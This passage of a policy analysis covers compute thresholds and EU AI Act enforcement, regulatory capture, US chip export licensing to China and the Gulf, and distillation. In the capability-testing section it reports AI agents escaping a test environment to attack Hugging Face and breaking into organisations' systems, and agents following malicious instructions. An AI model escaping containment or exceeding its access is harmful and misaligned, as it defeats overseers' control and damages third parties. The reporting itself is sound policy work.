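The last two rows also show the weakness of a compute threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of its benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the compute. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by formula as benchmark results improved, to keep it from going out of date. They also saw that someone could further train an open-weight model that fell just below the threshold.

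Lawmakers used compute anyway. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes this mainly to how easily compute identifies potentially dangerous models in advance, if imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly treats compute as an initial filter, and discusses capability evaluations among the alternatives.

### The American and European thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the developers it covered to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to report how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. It gave officials no power to refuse a release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, when no publicly known model had yet passed the threshold.

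The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 exceeds that threshold but would have fallen below the American one. By Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $10 million in 2023, so the European rule can apply to much smaller companies.

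The European threshold also allows exceptions. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its abilities or reach warrant it. This lets the Commission correct for cases such as DeepSeek-V3, but gives it more discretion.

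Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with systemic-risk models must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. An open licence can remove some of the documentation duties, but not for a systemic-risk model. The Act thus includes versions of most of the steps proposed in 2023, but it does not require developers to obtain a licence before release.

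### Capability tests as a legal trigger

A rule based on abilities would avoid the main error of a compute threshold, because it would cover an efficient model that could help build a weapon and exempt a huge one that could not. Altman had already described the threshold in terms of capabilities in his testimony. Anderljung and colleagues also defined frontier models by their potential for dangerous abilities, but conceded that a regulator would have to assess a model's danger before knowing whether the rule applied. Some of them preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new, broad abilities, with the amount of compute as a possible indicator.

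In 2023 they judged the available tests immature and wanted ones that worked the same way across models and relied as little as possible on the examiner's judgement. Results since then show how much scores still depend on test conditions.

A model's score depends partly on the tools and effort its testers give it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7 per cent of a standard set of programming problems in its ordinary setup, and 80.2 per cent when given extra compute to make several attempts and select the best. If the law had required a licence at 75 per cent, the model would have needed one only under the second procedure.

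Giving a model more tools can also make the test dangerous. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Removing internet access makes testing safer, but testers may then underestimate what the model can do online.

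The examiner must also decide how much evidence of danger is enough. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help towards biological or other mass-casualty weapons, though it had not established that the model did. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. This is sensible for a company acting voluntarily, but a licensing law would have to specify whether the developer must prove safety or the regulator must prove danger, and that choice would decide many borderline cases.

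Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said in October 2026 that companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing. But she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Making that a legal rule would discourage candour, because a developer could lose its market for describing its test results more frankly than a competitor with the same results.

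Finally, the result can depend on who runs the test. Developers know their models best but want them to pass, while a government may want a foreign rival's model to fail. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI published its methods and may well have measured correctly, but if a licence had depended on the result, DeepSeek would have had reason to ask for another body to test the model.

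The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the Commission will then be both examiner and enforcer.

### The argument that licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing feared that it would benefit the largest developers most, partly because the cost of compliance would be a smaller share of their spending. If tests, security and lawyers cost $5 million for each model, whatever its size, they would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50 per cent to that of a $10 million one.

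A second concern is who writes the standards. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI most of those people work for the dominant companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior information make AI especially prone to capture. Anderljung and colleagues gave the same warning about their own proposal. They added that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that narrow political interests or corrupt governments could abuse the licensing system.

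Developers of open-weight models also object that many of the proposed safeguards, such as identity checks, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model quickly, work only if the developer still controls the model. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open release brings large public benefits, but thought it might be prudent to delay it for potentially dangerous models until safe release was feasible. Stricter treatment of an open-weight model that really is dangerous is consistent with treating like cases alike, because nobody can recall published weights. But developers of closed models have a commercial interest in exaggerating that danger, since open-weight models compete with theirs.

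Opponents of a central regulator disagree about how much the largest firms want one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against central regulation partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that groups outside the industry, including teachers, lawyers, health-care providers and media companies, have reason to use an AI regulator to protect their own business.

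### What policy experts told interviewers

The best direct evidence from the period is an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest. Under this definition, a policy that suits companies is not capture if it also serves the public, nor is a bad policy that companies did not influence.

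The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. The team did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then classified the answers independently.

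In 15 interviews, experts said that AI companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, for example by promoting the argument that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9. Most interviewees feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that barriers to entry were a current concern. One said that AI companies had not yet built successful businesses worth protecting. The other thought that rules could add little to the barrier already posed by billion-dollar training runs.

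Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, but some described motives that fit the critics' account. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

These findings are modest evidence against the claim that licensing was mainly a plan to exclude competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews measured what informed people believed when no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. The point about unprofitable businesses is also weaker now, because the leading developers have billions of dollars in revenue to protect. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic than most of the interviewees and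 calls the industry's control of regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

### Replies to the objection

Supporters of licensing replied that a high threshold would exempt small firms. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a blanket exemption below about 10²⁶ operations, and subsidies for smaller companies that had to comply. A company that can spend $100 million on compute can probably afford a safety assessment.

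This answers the objection about cost as long as the threshold stays high. But the same paper suggests lowering it as algorithms improve, which would gradually bring in smaller firms. Keeping it fixed would spare those firms, but increasingly capable models would go unexamined. A regulator could ease this conflict by paying for the tests itself, though it would then need a budget and staff independent of the industry.

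Open procedures are the main reply to the objection about standards. If a regulator publishes drafts and invites comments, competitors and civil society can challenge a requirement that only one company can meet. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended independent experts, rotation of officials between roles, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated. Wei and colleagues added better funding for technical staff in government and disclosure of lobbying. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Companies have the resources to attend every meeting, and industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures the study cites.

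### The EU's powers and the American complaint

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, including before release. The Commission can also order developers to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power its spokesman Thomas Regnier emphasised on 11 September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

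The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Commission. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the models itself. The requests did not in themselves establish any violation, and in October the Commission was still reviewing replies.

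By then, American officials had complained for more than a year that European technology rules targeted US companies. Vice-President JD Vance warned foreign governments in February 2025 against "tightening the screws" on these companies. That August, Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules that he said discriminated against American firms and spared Chinese ones. In December, his trade representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral. The complaints mostly concerned digital taxes and the rules on competition and online content, under which the EU has imposed large fines. In July 2026 alone, it fined Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

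The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall mainly on US companies, because they train most of the largest models. This is the basis of the American case against the Act. Lobbying in Europe also gave these companies reason for suspicion. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Cédric O, a former senior French official and co-founder of Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral.

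The 10²⁵ presumption, however, applies regardless of a developer's nationality. Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, as have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Arab48 reports that the August requests went to Chinese companies too. If a model's size is a fair indication of its risk, it is not favouritism that the burden falls mostly on American firms because they build most of the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 is a reason to doubt that size is always a fair indication, so it matters how the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models.

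Enforcement is harder to judge. The Commission initially withheld the names and countries of the developers it questioned, but cash.ch has since identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The July incidents are an obvious reason to question both companies. Without a full list, outsiders cannot check whether the Commission asked European developers with similar models the same questions.

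## 2025 and early 2026: chip licences become negotiated deals

The United States gave up published quotas for chips while the European Union was preparing to apply a published threshold to AI models. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department said that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rules of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. Sellers could again ship to Poland as freely as to Spain. They still needed licences for China, the Gulf states and several dozen other countries, and no longer had a figure for how many chips each country could expect. Over the following months the administration settled the largest cases one by one, often after President Trump had met a chief executive or a foreign ruler.

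### The H20: a licence requirement, then a price

The first case had begun a month earlier with the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. On 9 April officials told the company in an is-informed letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS uses these private letters to require a licence from one company for something the published rules do not cover. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of exchanging data with other chips, and officials cited the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors on 15 April. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

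The letter was defensible on its merits, because it dealt with the H20's fast memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, said it faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip, so officials seem to have treated the two companies alike. But BIS had not published the requirement, and outsiders learned of it only because the two companies had to warn their shareholders of a large loss.

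On the day of the letter, NPR reported that the White House had dropped plans to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Either the report was wrong or the decision changed very quickly. In both cases, the episode illustrates that a meeting is weak evidence of what officials then do.

In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. The licences came in August, after Huang had met Trump again. In return, Huang agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AMD accepted the same share for the MI308. Trump told reporters that he had first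 asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down.

AMD got the same terms as Nvidia, so the deal is weak evidence of favouritism between them. The problem is that the payment did not reduce the security risk, since giving the government 15 per cent of the revenue did nothing to keep an H20 out of a supercomputer. Trump also called the chip obsolete, but if that was right, the government had no security reason to require a licence, let alone charge for one. The administration had a better argument in the trade talks, because the United States needed Chinese rare earths and a government may reasonably give up some security in one area to gain it in another. That argument supports granting the licences, but not charging for them.

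### Objections to the payment

Lawyers raised two main objections. The first is that the Constitution bars any tax or duty on articles exported from a state. The Supreme Court applied this ban strictly in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), striking down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of reflecting the cost of services to the shipper. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same defect. The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

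Defenders of the deal had answers to both objections. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and chips shipped from there to China are arguably not exported "from any State". Nvidia also agreed to pay, and it would have paid on its sales after receiving the licence, so the payment was arguably not a fee for processing an application. The consent argument is the weaker one, because Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chip without the government's permission. If officials may ask for any payment an applicant agrees to, the ban on fees has little effect.

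The government never settled how to collect the money. The White House said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had published no regulation requiring it. There was soon little to collect. According to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot*, the H20 brought in only about $50 million in the following quarter, and a 15 per cent share of that would have been about $7.5 million. Nvidia's revenue from China had been $17.1 billion in 2024. The two companies with the clearest right to challenge the arrangement in court also most wanted the licences.

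### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, and that he had informed President Xi Jinping. This time the government would take 25 per cent. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, 18 mainly used chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper, according to a count by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited by Asianet Newsable. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the Rubin chips due to follow them, remained off limits.

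Before the licence review began, Trump had already announced that he would allow H200 chips to be sold to China. According to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, based on Reuters reporting, the Commerce Department then sent the licence applications to the State, Energy and Defence Departments, which had 30 days to respond. An administration official insisted that the review was not a formality. But the regulations left the final decision to Trump, and an official who objected would have had to contradict him.

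Supporters of the sales, led by the White House AI adviser David Sacks, argued that American chips would take customers from Huawei and weaken its reason to catch up. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called large exports of the H200 "a significant strategic mistake" and said a lack of such chips was the one thing holding China back in AI. Trump also gave reasons unrelated to security, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

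Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) pointed out that the older and weaker A100 and H100 were in theory still controlled, while the H200 was not. This odd result arose because the announcement named products.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS turned the announcement into a general rule five weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The manufacturers' specifications show where the main products fall:

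| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is only 81 points above the MI325X, which the December policy also covered, according to JD Supra. BIS evidently chose the 2026 limit to fit chips that the president had already approved, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit an existing limit. The general wording still did some good, because it removed the H100 anomaly and gave AMD the same opening as Nvidia.

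To qualify for the review, an applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also certify that the buyer has physical security and screens its own customers, so that no military or blacklisted user can reach the chips over the internet. The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. These conditions fit the aims of preventing military use and protecting American supply, though an exporter must rely heavily on what a Chinese buyer tells it.

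The rule also caps exports of each product to China at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. This gives the market leader the largest Chinese allowance. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and if AMD had sold 100,000 MI325Xs, it could send up to 50,000. A company cannot use this rule to export a chip designed only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, because such a chip has no American sales to count and the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

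An applicant that meets every condition still has no right to a licence. BIS and the other agencies decide "on a case-by-case basis", and the rule contains no criteria for choosing between qualified applicants. BIS may also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The more favourable review is then suspended for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year. It published the rule without inviting comments first, as the 2018 Act allows.

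Alibaba can receive case-by-case review for an H200 bound for Hangzhou, but the same chip bound for its data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, because the rule keeps the old policy for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. BIS gave no reason for the difference, which is hard to explain by risk, since the Chinese army could presumably get access to the chip at least as easily in Hangzhou.

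The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change briefly in a press release. The Bureau quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler as saying that controls should change with technology and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This rationale differs greatly from Jake Sullivan's 2022 aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

### How the 25 per cent became an import duty

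The January rule contains no charge. The government collects the money through a separate tariff on semiconductors, which the president imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule.

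Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the chip's route to China. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and ships it to the United States for inspection. Customs collects 25 per cent of its value on arrival, and the exporter then sends it on. The exporter cannot avoid this charge by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for chips exported from abroad.

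This arrangement is much easier to defend in court than the 15 per cent, since the Constitution allows duties on imports. But the tariff exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it fell mainly on chips that would be re-exported. Critics can fairly call it an export tax collected at import. It also fits Section 232 awkwardly, because re-exported chips do not compete with American production. The government can answer that it needs the chips in the country for testing, but that would justify only routing them through the United States, not taxing them.

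### What reached China

Nvidia at first planned to send China 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips from existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The government published no criteria for choosing them.

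By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In November 2026 CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stored chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, twelve times the basic three-year quota the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country such as India.

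Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue. If the customs value matched the selling price, the duty on sales of that size would be about $600 million. In November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned a week earlier. CBS News notes that Nvidia's business in China was under growing scrutiny at the time. China's import limits would also have been a sufficient reason to stop the shipments.

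The larger trade may have been in weaker chips that comply with the export limits and so needed no negotiated deal. CNA relays a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of these chips, RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Even if only part of that order arrives, it will far exceed a quarter's licensed Hopper sales.

### China's leverage as a buyer

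China's government had begun to discourage purchases long before the H200. In July 2025, soon after Washington promised to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 had back doors. Over the following months, according to Business Day, the authorities barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. This helps explain why the H20 brought in so little after Nvidia won the right to sell it.

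After Trump's December announcement, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed. One proposal would have made each company buy a set proportion of Chinese chips along with its H200s. By July 2026, according to a report that CNA cites, officials had told several companies that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running those models.

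China therefore had its own licensing system for the same chips. Its officials decide firm by firm how many chips a company may import and for what use, and they publish neither the criteria nor the decisions. Large companies with direct access to ministries may well do better than small ones, but outsiders have even less information for comparing cases than in the United States.

These events support part of each side's argument in Washington. China's reluctance to allow H200 imports suggests that its officials, like Sacks, expected the chips to take business from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Chinese companies' eagerness to buy them supports McGuire's argument. By the end of October 2026 sellers in China were asking more than six million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, and buyers do not pay that much for a chip they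 can easily replace. The episode is also closer to the mutual dependence that Keohane and Nye expected than to a one-sided chokepoint, because American permission alone was not enough to make the sales happen.

### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited the Gulf in the week the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with 18,000 Blackwell chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. The American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. One year's imports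 would have been about ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule's basic quota allowed the Emirates over three years.

In return, the Emirates promised to tighten their safeguards against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The safeguards directly address the risk behind the licences, but the investment, like the factory in the case of Alder and Birch, does not. The US government never published the terms as an offer open to any country, so a state with equally good security but less money had no obvious way to get the same treatment.

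The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Microsoft said it received licences in September 2025 to send the Emirates chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. American operators thus got their licences before G42, the Emirati company, which is consistent with both a concern about diversion and a preference for American business.

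The agreement with the Emirates drew more suspicion than the others because of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family founded in 2024 with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff. On 1 May 2025, two weeks before the campus announcement, World Liberty said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves behind that currency. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million.

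The White House replied that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage and that there is no conflict of interest. Trump said that his sons handled the business and that he did not know about the investment. World Liberty denied that the deal was connected to chip policy. The New York Times investigated the Binance transaction and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

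The administration also had ordinary reasons to deal with the Emirates, which have capital, cheap energy and close military ties with the United States. President Biden's officials had already licensed some chips for Microsoft's data centres there. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same 35,000-chip authorisation as G42, and the reports about World Liberty describe no Saudi stake, although the Trump family business has licensed its name to property projects in the kingdom. The reports show that a company belonging to the president's family stood to gain from an investor whose other company needed his government's approval, but they do not establish that money bought the licences. Agencies usually keep officials with such an interest away from the decision because nobody can tell afterwards what influenced it, but US conflict-of-interest law largely exempts the president.

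### The rule on subsidiaries

The government also bargained with a rule that covered far more than chips. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that nobody may sell controlled American goods to without a licence. For years, a listed company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary, because the restriction did not automatically apply to legally separate companies.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, would have closed this gap. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties owned by 50 per cent or more, directly or through other companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that stakes were added together, so if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a firm and another owned 20 per cent, the rule covered the firm. It did not cover companies that a listed party controlled, for instance through board seats, without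 owning half. It also applied to firms owned by parties on a list of military users or by some people and companies under financial sanctions.

The rule was unusually even-handed. Officials no longer had to name each subsidiary, a step at which they could list one company and spare another. Instead, the rule set an ownership percentage that exporters could check themselves, though investigating who owned their customers would take a lot of work.

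The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 9 October, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which also included a 50 per cent ownership test. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths. The American suspension took effect on 10 November for one year.

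In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and BIS extended the suspension to match. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) confirms that the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027 and that the rule's text is unchanged. Without further action, the restrictions will return when the suspension ends. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before extending the suspension, and according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), it gave no substantive reason for the extension.

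The suspension applies to every subsidiary, so it favours none of them. It probably also served an American interest, because carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths. But nobody claimed that the subsidiaries had become less likely to pass goods to their parent companies. Once a government has traded away one security rule, foreign governments have reason to treat the others as negotiable, and companies have reason to follow the trade talks more closely than the regulations.

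### Evidence from tariff exemptions

Chip deals are so few, and licence files so confidential, that nobody can test statistically whether political connections affected the deals. The best available comparison comes from the first Trump administration. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied the tariffs that administration imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. Companies could ask the US Trade Representative, an office under the president, to exempt a product. The office said it would consider the harm to American interests, whether the product was available outside China and whether it was strategically important to China's industrial plans.

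Companies filed 52,747 requests. The study covers the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete records. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 per cent. For each company, the four economists recorded its spending on lobbying and the donations made by its political action committee, through which employees can fund candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election, before anyone knew about the tariffs, so companies could not have donated to win an exemption. They estimated how the chance of approval varied with donations, allowing for the company's size, profits, investment and industry, and for the type of product.

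Donations to the president's party went with more approvals, and donations to his opponents with fewer:

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 |

The economists scale donations by company size. For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation of Republican donations, a measure of how much companies typically differ, is only about $60,000. A one-standard-deviation increase would raise an average applicant's chance of approval from 14.6 to about 18.5 per cent. The economists estimate that political spending produced 94 additional approvals, after subtracting the exemptions that companies lost because of their donations. An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million.

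Lobbying can help for an innocent reason, since lobbyists may give officials useful facts. But a donation to a Democrat conveys no obvious fact that should count against an exemption for, say, bicycle parts, so Fotak and colleagues read the pattern as reward and punishment. The donation results held up when they compared companies within the same state, left out the industries that gave most to Republicans and allowed for the number of jobs at stake. The lobbying result was weaker in several of these tests. Donors still differ from other companies in ways that no data set fully records, so the study cannot rule out every other explanation for the strong association it found.

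The official criteria mattered too, although the paper is inconsistent about how much. It estimates that products on China's strategic list were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and says the office almost never approved them. But in its summary table, such products make up 62 per cent of the approved requests and only 35 per cent of the rejected ones, so the two accounts cannot both be right. The donation results do not depend on this, since they appear in a version of the analysis that leaves the criteria out.

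The executive branch controls chip licences, as it does these tariff exemptions, and decides both product by product without having to justify its choices in detail. The temptation to favour donors may be stronger with chips, because the sums are far larger than $51 million and a licence benefits only the company that holds it. A tariff exemption granted to one company covered every other importer of the same product, so a favour to a donor also helped its competitors.

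But the same study also gives a reason not to assume that its result applies to chip licences. The same test, run on 14,671 requests to the Commerce Department for exemption from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, found no relation between donations and approval. The Commerce Department now licenses chips as well, but under different conditions. It posted the tariff requests publicly and took objections from competitors, and an inspector general oversaw the process. It also approved almost 89 per cent of the requests, so it had less to ration. Chip licensing has no such public files, and Trump himself announced the outcome of the largest cases.

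The data also come from a single administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists wrote that they were only then obtaining records of the few exemptions decided by President Biden's officials. Donations of $60,000 may also be the wrong thing to measure in a market with two main American sellers, whose chief executives can telephone the president. A comparable study of chips would need the dates, terms and outcomes of all licence applications. Some bills in Congress would require regular reports on licences. The Commerce Department's record with steel suggests that publishing this information might itself reduce favouritism.

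## 2025 and 2026: what distillation transfers and how developers try to prevent it

A developer that is short of chips can save some of the compute it would otherwise need through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, note that OpenAI offers it to customers as a service. The dispute is over developers that distil a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, though distillation itself is not illegal, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

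### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. An image classifier does the same for its labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong answers also contain information. Given an image of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot", and a student model trained on these probabilities can learn from that difference.

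Their method runs each example through both models and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = α × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−log q_correct)

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to answer i, and qᵢ is the student's. The first bracket is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The second bracket applies when the developer knows the correct answer, and depends only on the probability the student gives to that answer. The weight α balances the two, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher.

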